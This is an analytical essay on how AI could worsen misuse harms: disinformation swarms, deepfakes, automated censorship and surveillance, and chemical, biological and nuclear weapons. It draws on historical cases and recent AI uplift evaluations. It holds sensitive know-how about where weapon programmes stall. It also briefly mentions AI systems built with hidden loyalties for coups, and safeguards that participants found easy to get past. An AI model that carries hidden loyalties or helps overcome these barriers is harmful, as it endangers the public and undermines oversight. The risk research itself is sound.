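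Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to harass critics. Thousands of personas could send a journalist abuse that looked spontaneous and changed with each reply, and the journalist might withdraw from public life before anyone found out that the abusers were artificial. Disinformation would then act as censorship by frightening critics into silence. Schroeder and colleagues say all of these harms depend on how platforms are run. Sites that reward engagement regardless of its source make swarms more effective, while a shift towards verified news outlets and smaller communities may weaken them.

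### The reply from supply and demand

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) make the main reply in *Misinformation reloaded?*, arguing that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. Misinformation is already free and plentiful online, yet the average internet user sees very little of it, and a small group of very active users accounts for most of the consumption. Those users tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. They look for stories that support what they already believe, and human writers already supply plenty. More supply would matter only if many people wanted falsehoods they could not find, or if attention could grow with the number of posts.

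Simon, Altay and Mercier apply similar reasoning to quality. Photoshop has let people make convincing false images for decades, yet many propagandists still use crude edits or real pictures taken out of context. People also read far more reliable news than misinformation, so AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to shift the balance between them. For instance, if people read 50 reliable items for every misleading one, doubling the number of misleading items they read would raise the misleading share only from about 2 to 4 percent.

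On personalisation, they point to the cost of reaching people, as Kapoor and colleagues do. Political advertising also has small effects, whether or not campaigns tailor it. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) return to the question after the 2024 elections and conclude that AI mattered much less than traditional influences, such as politicians' willingness to lie. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in American general elections, in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom people voted for. American campaigns and their supporters nonetheless spent more than $15 billion in the 2024 election cycle.

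This is a strong reply to the claim that text that is easy to produce will by itself mislead the public. It is weaker against swarms, which could also make distribution easier by liking and sharing posts, since this changes what a platform shows to everyone. Swarms also imitate people as well as articles, and someone who is not interested in false stories may still want to know what their neighbours think. The 2023 article set aside chatbots that befriend people and then mislead them, calling the possibility entirely speculative. The small effect of an advertisement is weak evidence of what a trusted companion could do. Limited attention also doesn't protect against harassment, where the intended audience may be a single person who has to read the messages.

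Another limit of the reply is that Simon, Altay and Mercier rely mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies with competitive news media. They accept that AI could do more damage in other countries, where most people live. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) examines the risks that swarms pose to democracy and development in Africa.

### The liar's dividend

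Fakes can also do harm without persuading anyone. Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, describe a "liar's dividend": once the public knows that convincing fakes are common, a guilty person can more easily dismiss real evidence as fake. For example, a politician caught on video taking a bribe could claim the video was fake. That would sound desperate if viewers thought only one such video in a hundred was fake, but if they thought it was one in three, many would withhold judgement, and supporters who wanted an excuse would have a plausible one.

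Chesney and Citron expect authoritarian leaders to benefit when people stop trusting what they see and hear, because truth then becomes a matter of opinion and power goes to those whose opinions are most prominent. A government that controls television, for example, could leave an activist's phone recording online and tell viewers that AI had made it.

Simon, Altay and Mercier answer that the tactic is older than generative AI. Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape, a recording of his own remarks about women, well before today's tools existed. They find limited evidence that such denials work, and think that partisanship and prior trust in the speaker matter more than the technology's capabilities. The liar's dividend is therefore an old excuse that AI strengthens. But the supply-and-demand argument does not refute it, because the excuse depends on how common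 people believe fakes to be, and they may believe fakes are common without having seen one. Warnings about fakes can therefore add to the problem, and Simon and Altay caution that alarm about AI and elections could itself reduce trust in democracy.

### Censorship without censors

Officials who read posts, report the writers and make arrests can refuse orders, leak documents or join a rival, so a ruler has to keep enough of them loyal. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI could do most of these officials' work. A ruler could then suppress more speech while depending on fewer people, and would lose one of the main reasons for restraint.

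The effect on secrecy alone could be large. A government that checks a million posts a day, with censors who can each read a thousand, would need 1,000 censors. If each had a 0.5 percent chance of leaking the instructions in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 99 percent. If software sorted the posts and passed only one in a hundred to a person, ten censors would be enough, and the yearly chance of a leak would fall to about 5 percent.

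In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considered how a totalitarian regime might last indefinitely. He saw succession as a central weakness, because the Soviet and Chinese systems became milder after Stalin and Mao died and were replaced by leaders less committed to total control. He also thought that free neighbouring countries weaken a totalitarian state by showing its people an alternative, which made him wary of world government. Loyalty is also a concern in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could replace soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup now requires, and that insiders could build AI systems with hidden loyalties to one person.

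Even if this argument is right, rulers would still need people to maintain the software, supply the chips and guard the building. A ruler with ten censors also depends more on each of them than a ruler with a thousand does. A secretly disloyal engineer could do more damage than a disloyal clerk.

Another reply is that a ruler who punishes complaints stops hearing about problems, such as corrupt officials and unsafe dams, until they are hard to ignore. AI may not supply the missing information, because it learns from what people dared to write and what censors left in place. Software trained on last year's banned phrases can find similar ones, but may miss a new grievance that people have learned to express indirectly. A chatbot trained on censored text could also give the government's own officials incomplete answers.

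A government can avoid some of this loss of information. It can keep an uncensored model for its own analysts, or track purchases and movements as well as words. It can also leave some complaints online to read them while stopping people from organising. But people behave differently when they know a government is watching. Bostrom expects constant surveillance to make them more guarded and conventional, which would make even a complete record a poor guide to their opinions. Lost information is therefore a disadvantage of censorship for a ruler, but it does not make censorship impossible, since a regime can govern badly and still stay in power.

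In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin rates lasting, expansionist totalitarianism as moderately to highly severe but of low plausibility, and thinks a smaller increase in authoritarianism is more likely. Martin acknowledges that these ratings rest on intuition, but the argument about loyalty also supports the smaller increase best, because a government that already censors would only need to automate part of the work.

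### When the cure for one harm worsens another

Bostrom considers several ways to make a vulnerable world safe. Stopping technological development everywhere would be unrealistic and ruinously expensive. Suppressing dangerous knowledge would be at best a stopgap, because other people would rediscover it. The general solution he finds to cheap weapons of mass destruction is preventive policing, which means watching people closely enough to catch anyone who begins to prepare an attack.

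Bostrom's example of what this might involve is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck, AI interprets the recordings as they arrive, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He estimated that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system would take less than 1 percent of world economic output. He does not recommend building it or say whether the benefits would outweigh the dangers, which he says include protecting despots from rebellion. The AI would also do the reading and reporting that rulers have needed loyal people to do.

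Waiting until the danger is obvious might not work, because a surveillance system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery could spread within days. Bostrom therefore raises the possibility of building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused, though he admits this could make oppression more likely. Martin calls the gradual spread of such surveillance to other purposes "mission creep".

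Remedies for disinformation create similar conflicts. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that platforms look for coordinated behaviour instead of judging what is true, which would keep the platforms out of political arguments. But requiring real identities online would expose dissidents who depend on anonymity, and a government could use official counter-propaganda agents to suppress dissent. Chesney and Citron reject a general ban on deepfakes partly because officials might use it to punish people who parody them.

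In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for avoiding this trade by investing in resilience. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity and the internet did, leaving institutions time to adapt. They think restricting powerful models to a few trusted holders would be hard to enforce, and would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They would put most defences against misuse outside the model. A request to a chatbot for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is a marketer or a swindler, but an email provider can check incoming messages for signs of fraud. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. They still expect the pace of human and organisational change to determine its effects,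 and consider society's resilience the most neglected protection.

The reply to those who favour resilience is that it needs time and a defence that works. The public may have neither against a new pathogen, even if it has both against a false story, and Bostrom warns that some weapons may never have an adequate defence. If even one such attack would be intolerable, preparing to limit the damage is not enough. Yet surveillance also needs time, and people bear its drawbacks even if the threat never appears. Better disease monitoring and faster vaccine production would be worth having against natural epidemics even if no attack came.

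The choice between resilience and mass surveillance also depends on which step of an attack is hardest. If Montague is right that a globally dangerous new agent requires a large development programme, intelligence agencies can look for the programme without monitoring most people. Bostrom himself lists narrower precautions, such as background checks in certain laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting everyone own a machine that makes it. These measures would involve monitoring some scientists and suppliers, but would do little to help a government read its citizens' messages.

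## What earlier weapons, mass media and censorship systems show

After the cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, several senior American politicians and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a CBRN weapon within five or ten years. No such attack had happened by the time *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisited those predictions, roughly 25 years after the cult was active. AI is likely to worsen an old harm most where it supplies something that used to be scarce, so it helps to know what earlier weapon makers, propagandists and censors were short of.

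### A rich cult that mostly failed

Few terrorist groups have had as much to spend as Aum. It began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s, and by 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and controlled about two dozen properties there, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Japanese police concluded that its assets exceeded $1 billion at their peak, according to the Mackenzie Institute's *Terrorism Profiles*. Aum spent only a small part of this on biological weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, put the cost at about $10 million over six years in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*.

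Most of what outsiders know about the programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), for which Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. The cult's biological weapons appear to have harmed nobody. Members released large amounts of what they had made near the Japanese parliament, the Imperial Palace, an airport and two American naval bases, and the authorities did not notice. One member fell into a tank of the supposed poison, nearly drowned and showed no sign of illness. The cult's chemical weapons, however, killed 20 people and made thousands ill in attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and Tokyo in 1995, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

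Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the study, attributed the difference to the skills each weapon required. A trained chemist could follow a recipe, but a biologist needed "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria", and the cult's leading biologist had trained on viruses.

The cult also managed its scientists badly. Its leaders took part in the daily work, even driving the trucks, and often exaggerated the progress of their projects to please the cult's founder, Shoko Asahara. The Japanese police were lax in pursuing Aum, but when they arrested three of its leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. Asahara eventually decided that the Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

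Bleek thinks the biological programme had so many faults that fixing any one of them would probably not have saved it. But he blames bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, so a more careful group might get further. Danzig and colleagues were more impressed by the cult's persistence. They wrote that "Terrorists need time; time will be used for trial and error", as quoted in the Fox News article *Study*. Their rule of thumb was that makers of conventional bombs need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years.

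Aum therefore had money, premises and several years, but lacked experienced bacteriologists and people willing to tell Asahara bad news. Expert advice might have partly made up for the lack of bacteriologists, but it would have done little to get bad news to Asahara, since leaders who were already reporting false progress had no reason to pass on advice that their projects were failing.

### The skill that instructions leave out

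The Soviet Union had far more scientists and time than Aum. Its biological weapons programme lasted about sixty years and cost an estimated $35 billion, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, yet its work on engineered pathogens never got past the exploratory stage.

Written instructions were not enough to transfer a weapon from one Soviet site to another. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how a Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent it to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, for production. The plant received samples and extensive protocols but could not make the weapon until a team from the institute came to work with its staff. Adapting the process to the plant's equipment and conditions took three more years. In all, it took five years to produce the weapon, and the result still differed from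 the original.

What was missing was tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks most threat assessments define this too narrowly, as laboratory tips that somebody could write down. Individuals may have habits that matter to an experiment without being aware of them. Teams also have knowledge that no member has alone, and it tends to be lost when the team splits up. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), an article that preceded the book, she had already used the American and Soviet programmes to argue that assembling the right information and expertise does not guarantee a weapon.

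Secrecy makes all of this harder, because people learn by talking to one another and a covert programme has to limit who talks to whom. The Soviet authorities kept the parts of their programme apart, which caused repeated trouble when work moved from the laboratory to the factory. In Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a discussion of the book, Lynn Eden summarises how rigid planning, shortages and secrecy led Soviet staff to concentrate on correct procedure and sometimes to fake results. But she also cites a report that the same programme produced "hundreds of tons" of anthrax bacteria. Bad management made the programme slow and wasteful, but a superpower could absorb waste that a small group could not.

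Ben Ouagrham-Gormley extends the argument to AI. A chatbot's advice, she argues, is one more set of written instructions, and a beginner cannot tell when it is wrong. She wants analysts to ask how a new tool affects a whole weapons programme, including production and delivery, not only the design of an agent. She also favours export controls and inspections, partly because they disrupt even programmes they fail to expose. Aum's reaction to the 1990 arrests supports this point.

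Researchers at SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, think this tradition has made people complacent. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak object that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, but needs months to years to learn to adapt a procedure to local conditions, and years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only the basic skills. Those skills are common. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year, some of them still at school, enter iGEM, a competition to engineer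 living organisms.

The disagreement is therefore about which skills the easiest dangerous act requires. The Stepnogorsk plant needed five years, but it was making a military weapon in bulk. A terrorist could settle for much less, so the task would probably be easier. Aum did settle for less, though, and failed even with a doctoral-level virologist in charge.

SecureBio's figures are also a problem for its argument. If basic skills are enough, a very large number of people could already carry out an attack, yet almost none of them do. Perhaps the easy route is harder than it looks, or perhaps hardly anyone with the training wants to carry out an attack. In the second case, teaching more people would add to the risk mainly if those who want to attack are unusually likely to lack training. The Soviet record and the number of biology degrees can't settle these questions.

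Revill and Jefferson argued that information and communications technology had helped make tacit knowledge less of an obstacle. More recently, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans traced part of the novices' failure in a 2025 laboratory trial to bad advice from the AI models rather than the novices' lack of hands-on practice.

### Why nuclear weapons need more than knowledge

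Biological materials exist in nature and in ordinary laboratories, so the hardest part of a biological programme comes after a group has obtained them. With nuclear weapons, the hardest part is obtaining the material. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are called fissile materials because their atoms can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium can't be used because less than 1 percent of it is the useful isotope, and separating that isotope from an almost identical one takes a large industrial plant. Plutonium has to be made in a reactor and then extracted by chemically processing intensely radioactive fuel. These facilities are hard to hide and need specialised equipment that exporting countries control.

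In the mid-1960s, an American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested how much protection secrecy gave. In the Nth Country Experiment, as it became known, the laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from published sources. They produced a credible design in about three years. The experiment was in effect an early uplift study without a comparison group, and it suggests that the knowledge required for a basic design was already a weak barrier before personal computers existed. It provides less evidence about the engineering skill needed to build a bomb, because the physicists did not have to build one.

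Aum's pursuit of nuclear weapons ended at the first obstacle. The cult bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium, but even if it had mined some, it would have had no way to enrich it.

Governments can overcome this obstacle, although organisation matters for them too. Eden describes Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's research on Iraq and Libya, where scientists who feared their dictators gave them unrealistic timetables and progress reports, and both nuclear programmes failed. For small groups, the decisive limit has been fissile material. Better answers to physics questions would not give them any, although AI could still help a state engineer an enrichment plant.

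### What hills reveal about radio

Propagandists have needed a way to reach people and an audience inclined to respond, but they have rarely had trouble writing enough material. Radio provides some of the best evidence on how much reach and a receptive audience each matter.

The effect of propaganda is hard to measure because people choose what to listen to. If listeners to a station that calls for violence turn out to be more violent, the broadcasts may have changed them, or violent people may have preferred the station. Researchers can get around this problem by comparing places where terrain, rather than choice, determines who hears the broadcasts. Suppose two villages are equally far from a transmitter and similar in wealth and population, but a hill blocks the signal to one of them. If the hill is the only relevant difference within many such pairs, any difference in later behaviour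 is due to the radio.

The weak point is the assumption that hills affect violence only by blocking the radio signal. Hills can also obstruct the roads militias use, so researchers have to compare places with similar terrain and access and rely on the remaining variation in signal. If people who heard the station influence people in nearby villages who could not, the gap between the two kinds of village shrinks, and a simple comparison understates the total effect.

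David Yanagizawa-Drott applied this method to Rwanda, where the station RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority before and during the genocide of 1994. In an early version of the study, he used the hills to predict which villages could receive the station and counted prosecutions to measure how many people had taken part in the violence (Yanagizawa, 2009). *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) attributes about 51,000 perpetrators to the broadcasts, roughly 10 percent of the overall violence. The broadcasts increased participation by both militias and ordinary civilians. For militia violence, the spillover to neighbouring villages was larger than the direct effect on villages with reception.

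That effect is enormous in human terms but still limited, since it implies that about 460,000 perpetrators would have taken part without the station. The count also depends on the courts, so the estimate would be too high if prosecutors worked harder in places where they knew people had listened to RTLM.

The political scientist Scott Straus objected more generally that the radio messages mattered only "when situated in a broader context of violence". Yanagizawa-Drott's method cannot disprove this, as Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* points out. The method measures what the radio added in Rwanda in 1994, when militias were already organised and a war was under way, not what the same broadcasts would have done in a country at peace.

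Evidence from Germany suggests that radio's political effect depended on who controlled the broadcasts. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared areas with better and worse radio access before and after Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. Under the democratic Weimar government, which broadcast pro-government political news, the Nazi vote grew more slowly in places with access to radio. After the Nazis took over the broadcasts, one month of their propaganda fully undid the effect of the previous years, according to an earlier version of the paper.

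Radio technology and its audience were almost the same before and after the Nazis took power, so it is hard to call radio inherently good or bad for democracy. The scarce resource was control of broadcasting, which the Nazis gained by taking office. If they could take their opponents off the air, they did not need to write more persuasive material.

Once the dictatorship was established, radio also helped it recruit party members and encouraged ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities. Propaganda thus supplied some of the unpaid labour that repression requires. But Adena and colleagues found that Nazi broadcasts worked best where antisemitism had historically been strong and backfired where it had been weak. An estimate based only on the first kind of place would have greatly overstated the broadcasts' power, and a national average would have hidden the backlash.

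### Russian accounts and American voters

Social media let anyone distribute propaganda without a transmitter. Russia's Internet Research Agency, for example, could publish to Americans during the 2016 presidential election for little more than the wages of its staff in St Petersburg.

Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter*, studied about 1,500 Americans who answered surveys at several points in 2016 and let the researchers link their answers to their Twitter accounts. The researchers used the accounts each person followed to work out which Russian posts could have appeared in that person's feed. They then checked whether people with more exposure changed their political attitudes more, or voted differently from what their earlier answers would predict.

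They detected no effect on attitudes, voting or polarisation, which Schroeder and colleagues attribute to the cost and slowness of human staff. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent could have seen about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, against 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. Most users' exposure was below that average, because a small number of users accounted for most of the total. Strong Republicans saw far more of the posts than others, and most of them already opposed Hillary Clinton.

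This design is weaker than the radio studies because users chose whom to follow, whereas hills affected who could receive the radio broadcasts. The researchers could measure which posts were available to a user but not whether the user read them. They also studied only Twitter, so their result does not cover Facebook or the Democratic Party emails that Russian military intelligence stole and leaked. A sample of 1,500 people could also miss a very small effect, which can matter in an election decided by fewer than 80,000 votes in three states. The study does, fairly convincingly, rule out a large effect on ordinary Twitter users.

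In Rwanda, RTLM reached people who had few other sources and could act on its instructions because of the killing around them. The Russian accounts, by contrast, competed with about 140 posts a day from politicians and the national press, and most reached people who already agreed with them. In both cases, the audience and its circumstances limited the propagandists more than the supply of text did, as one would expect from Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument about demand.

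### The people who read the posts

Unlike propagandists, censors have to deal with everything that other people write, and they cannot remove a post until a person or program has understood it well enough to flag it.

In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts tracked what Chinese censors took down. Their software downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services soon after users published them, then checked later which had disappeared. Censors had removed about 13 percent. The researchers compared removed and surviving posts on the same subjects, expecting censors to remove criticism of the government more often.

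Social media users in China could harshly attack officials and policies without having their posts removed. Censors instead removed posts about events that could bring crowds into the streets, whether the posts supported or opposed the government. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, for instance, a rumour that iodised salt protected against radiation set off a rush to buy salt in one province. Censors deleted posts about it, although salt was not a political subject. The government seems to have feared crowds it had not organised.

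Downloading published posts misses any that a website holds back before anyone sees them. *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China* (2014) describes an experiment the same three researchers ran to address this. They opened accounts on 100 Chinese sites and submitted about 1,200 posts of their own, randomly varying whether a post concerned collective action and whether it favoured the government. Because they assigned the content at random, hidden differences between the people posting could not explain the results. Posts about collective action were again much more likely to be censored, and criticism alone made little difference.

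King, Pan and Roberts also started their own social media site in China and asked their software supplier how to comply with the censorship rules. The software could automatically hold posts containing certain keywords, and many sites used this function. But keywords did not reliably show what a post meant. A post praising the police for dispersing a protest uses most of the same words as one calling for another protest, so people had to make the final decisions. The supplier's staff recommended hiring two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From that ratio, the researchers estimated that Chinese social media companies employed between 50,000 and 75,000 censors, not counting the government's own internet police.

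Their third study, *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (2017), covers posts that the government wrote itself and is the source of the estimate of 448 million a year. It started from a leaked archive of emails from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in south-eastern China. The archive contained more than 43,000 posts that government workers had written and reported to the office. Nearly all the writers were employees of ordinary government departments, rather than the freelancers paid by the post whom many people had imagined. The writers mostly avoided arguing with critics.

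The researchers extrapolated from one district to the whole of China, so the 448 million figure is much less certain than the findings about what the posts contained. The leak also shows the risk a ruler takes by relying on many officials. Without it, outsiders would know much less about how the system worked.

These figures allow a rough comparison between the labour of writing posts and of reading them. If a government employee needed two minutes to write each post, 448 million posts would take about 15 million hours, or the full-time work of roughly 7,500 people. The companies needed at least 50,000 people to read and delete posts. The two minutes is a guess, but even at ten minutes a post, writing would have taken fewer than 40,000 workers. Before language models, Chinese censorship therefore needed more people to read what citizens had written than to write posts, and a machine that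 could read would have saved more labour than one that could write.

The saving would also affect which governments can censor in this way. China could afford tens of thousands of readers because its large internet companies paid for them. A poorer government without such an industry had cheaper and cruder options, such as shutting down the internet during a protest, which also stops businesses from working. But these studies use data from the early 2010s, and the Chinese government may have become less tolerant of criticism since then. A censor who wants to remove all criticism has much more to read than one who looks only for calls to gather.

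### Thin records and a new kind of tool

The evidence on weapons comes from very few cases. Bleek counts only two known attempts by non-state actors to make and spread biological weapons of the kind that Aum wanted: Aum's own, and the anthrax letters sent to American news organisations and senators in 2001, which killed five people. The FBI attributed the letters to a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the sender already had the skills and workplace that Aum lacked. Neither attempt caused mass casualties, but two cases cannot show that the chance of mass casualties is low. Even if each attempt had had a 50 percent chance of causing them, there would have been a one in four chance that neither did.

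The cases are also unrepresentative, since historians can study only those that left a record. For weapons, this survivorship bias could mislead in either direction. Groups that gave up after a month are mostly unknown, which makes building a weapon look easier than it is, but secret state programmes that worked well may be unknown too, which makes it look harder. The direction of the bias is easier to predict in research on propaganda. Economists studied RTLM because a genocide followed its broadcasts, and a station whose calls for violence went unheeded would have attracted much less attention. The average hate broadcast therefore probably has a much smaller effect than Yanagizawa-Drott found.

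None of the tools in these earlier cases could answer a question. When the staff at Stepnogorsk failed in their own attempt to follow the protocols, scientists had to travel from Russia to explain why. Search engines made documents easier to get, but users still had to find and combine the right ones. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that it makes a stark difference "whether you can just type a question and get all the information synthesized". Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would reply that the synthesis is still only text. Her history can't be used to settle the disagreement, because every novice in it worked either from documents or with a human expert in the room, and a chatbot differs from both.

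## Tests and trials of AI help with biological and chemical weapons

Researchers have begun to measure how much a chatbot helps someone make a weapon, because no one can learn this from history. They give AI models exam questions, compare people who plan with and without AI, and watch beginners attempt harmless laboratory work. Models now outscore nearly all the experts who take the same tests, and they help beginners a great deal with problems solved on a computer. In the largest laboratory trial, which used mid-2025 models, AI made no detectable difference to how many beginners finished the work.

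### Models that outscore virologists

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety built the best-known of these tests, the Virology Capabilities Test. Each of its 322 questions describes a problem in a virology laboratory, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. An answer is correct only if it identifies every true statement and no false ones. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR.

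OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document describing the model and its safety tests, reports that the 36 experts who set the human standard averaged only 22.1 percent. Much of the reason is the strict marking, which gives credit for a question only if every statement in it is judged correctly. If judgements are independent, an expert who judges each statement correctly 78 percent of the time would get a six-statement question right only about 22 percent of the time (0.78⁶). With 91 percent accuracy per statement, the score would be about 57 percent, close to the 58 percent that Anthropic measured for its model Claude Mythos 5.1. The model did outperform the experts, but the experts are much better virologists than their average suggests.

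The test also no longer distinguishes between strong models. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57 percent in April 2026, and neither its successors nor GPT-6 Astra did clearly better. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four tests of how much models help novices, because models may have reached the highest level of ability those tests can measure.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, exceeded the company's warning level on three of those four tests. It fell short on a test of correcting faulty laboratory procedures, scoring 41 percent, below the 54 percent that OpenAI sets as the level of a strong expert. Refusals make some of the other scores hard to interpret. On 60 questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, Astra scored 63 percent, below the experts' 80 percent, but it declined to answer many of them fully. OpenAI counts every such refusal as correct to get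 an upper limit, which raised the score to 90 percent and implies 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. OpenAI treats the model as able to give novices meaningful help, but calls this a precaution that laboratory trials might overturn.

Companies choose and mark most of these tests themselves, so outside results are a useful check. SecureBio tested an earlier OpenAI model with the company's biological filters switched off and published the results in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The model outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. It scored 68 percent on one that covers facts only a handful of specialists in the world know. SecureBio's scientists also questioned the model freely and found that it helped them with expert work, though they still had to supply judgement and perspective.

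The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on its own chemistry and biology questions. People with doctorates or equivalent experience average 48 percent in chemistry and 38 percent in biology. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models first matched these experts on open-ended questions in 2024 and have since outscored them by up to 60 percent. Models were also up to 90 percent better than human experts at suggesting what had gone wrong in a laboratory experiment.

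Models do less well when a task requires originality. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compares AI agents with biologists with doctorates. The agents matched or beat the biologists on well-documented technical procedures, but had mixed results on tasks requiring biological creativity. This difference matters for the thresholds in company policies because help with documented procedures could make known weapons accessible to more people, whereas a new weapon would require ideas that are not in the literature.

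### From a computer design to a weapon

Some AI systems design molecules or genetic sequences instead of answering questions. In an early example, software in a 2022 chemistry study cited by Hendrycks and colleagues proposed 40,000 candidate toxic molecules. The researchers made none of them, so their toxicity remained a prediction.

In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They built about 300 of the designs and found 16 that worked. Designing a whole working virus by computer is closer to a new ability than to an easier way to do something already possible. But roughly 95 percent of the designs failed, and the researchers had to test them in a laboratory to find out which. They also started from one of the most thoroughly studied viruses in biology.

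Anyone with a design still has to make it, check that it behaves as predicted, produce enough of it, keep it stable and deliver it. A computer can help plan these stages but cannot carry them out. Anthropic asked chemists to devise attacks with Claude Mythos 5, a model it released in June 2026. Their plans looked plausible on paper but depended on untested physics and on increases in scale that the model could not work out how to achieve.

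General language models are also becoming capable of designing genetic sequences. Anthropic and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics gave models genetic sequences with measurements of how well each one performed, then asked for better ones. The data were unpublished, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 matched the strongest of 57 people who had attempted the task, but describes the test as "necessary but insufficient" evidence of an ability to design new biological sequences.

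The comparison may understate what the model can do. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, estimates that the human participants' resources cost two to ten times as much as the model's. Models often do better on hard problems when they have more computing time.

### Trials on a computer

In the first uplift trials, participants wrote plans. In 2024, RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written by teams with a language model and those written by teams with the internet alone. That year, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave half of each group GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, those with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest,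 because the models they tested were far weaker than today's.

A later trial by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers, found a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use several leading models with novices who had only the internet. ("In silico" means on a computer.) The participants worked through eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. The 95 percent confidence interval, which is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, was 2.63 to 6.87, so even the lower end is a large gain.

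The 4.16 comes from pooling all eight sets and does not mean that scores quadrupled on each one. Zhang and colleagues describe a roughly fourfold rise on one test as the most extreme case. The trial was also small. Ten people without a scientific background did the written tests, alternating between working with and without AI, and 47 people with technical training did the coding tasks. All participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

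Zhang and colleagues had expert results for four of the tests, and novices with AI outscored the experts on three. However, the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The result shows that a novice with AI can answer questions that would challenge a specialist with limited time, but it doesn't show that the novice could replace the specialist.

The models often did better alone than when novices used them. People sometimes failed to ask for the best answer or did not recognise it when they got it. Human skill therefore limited the gain even in tasks done on a computer, and better training or easier software could increase the gain without any improvement in the models. Safeguards limited the gain much less, as 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted.

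In a trial closer to practical work, AISI asked people without expertise to write laboratory procedures for recreating a virus, then tested in a real laboratory whether the procedures were feasible. People were almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure with AI as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. This is strong evidence that AI widens access to written expertise, although a person with a feasible procedure must still be able to follow it.

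### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience were asked to carry out a common, harmless procedure with bacteria over three days. Five had the internet and OpenAI's model o1, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

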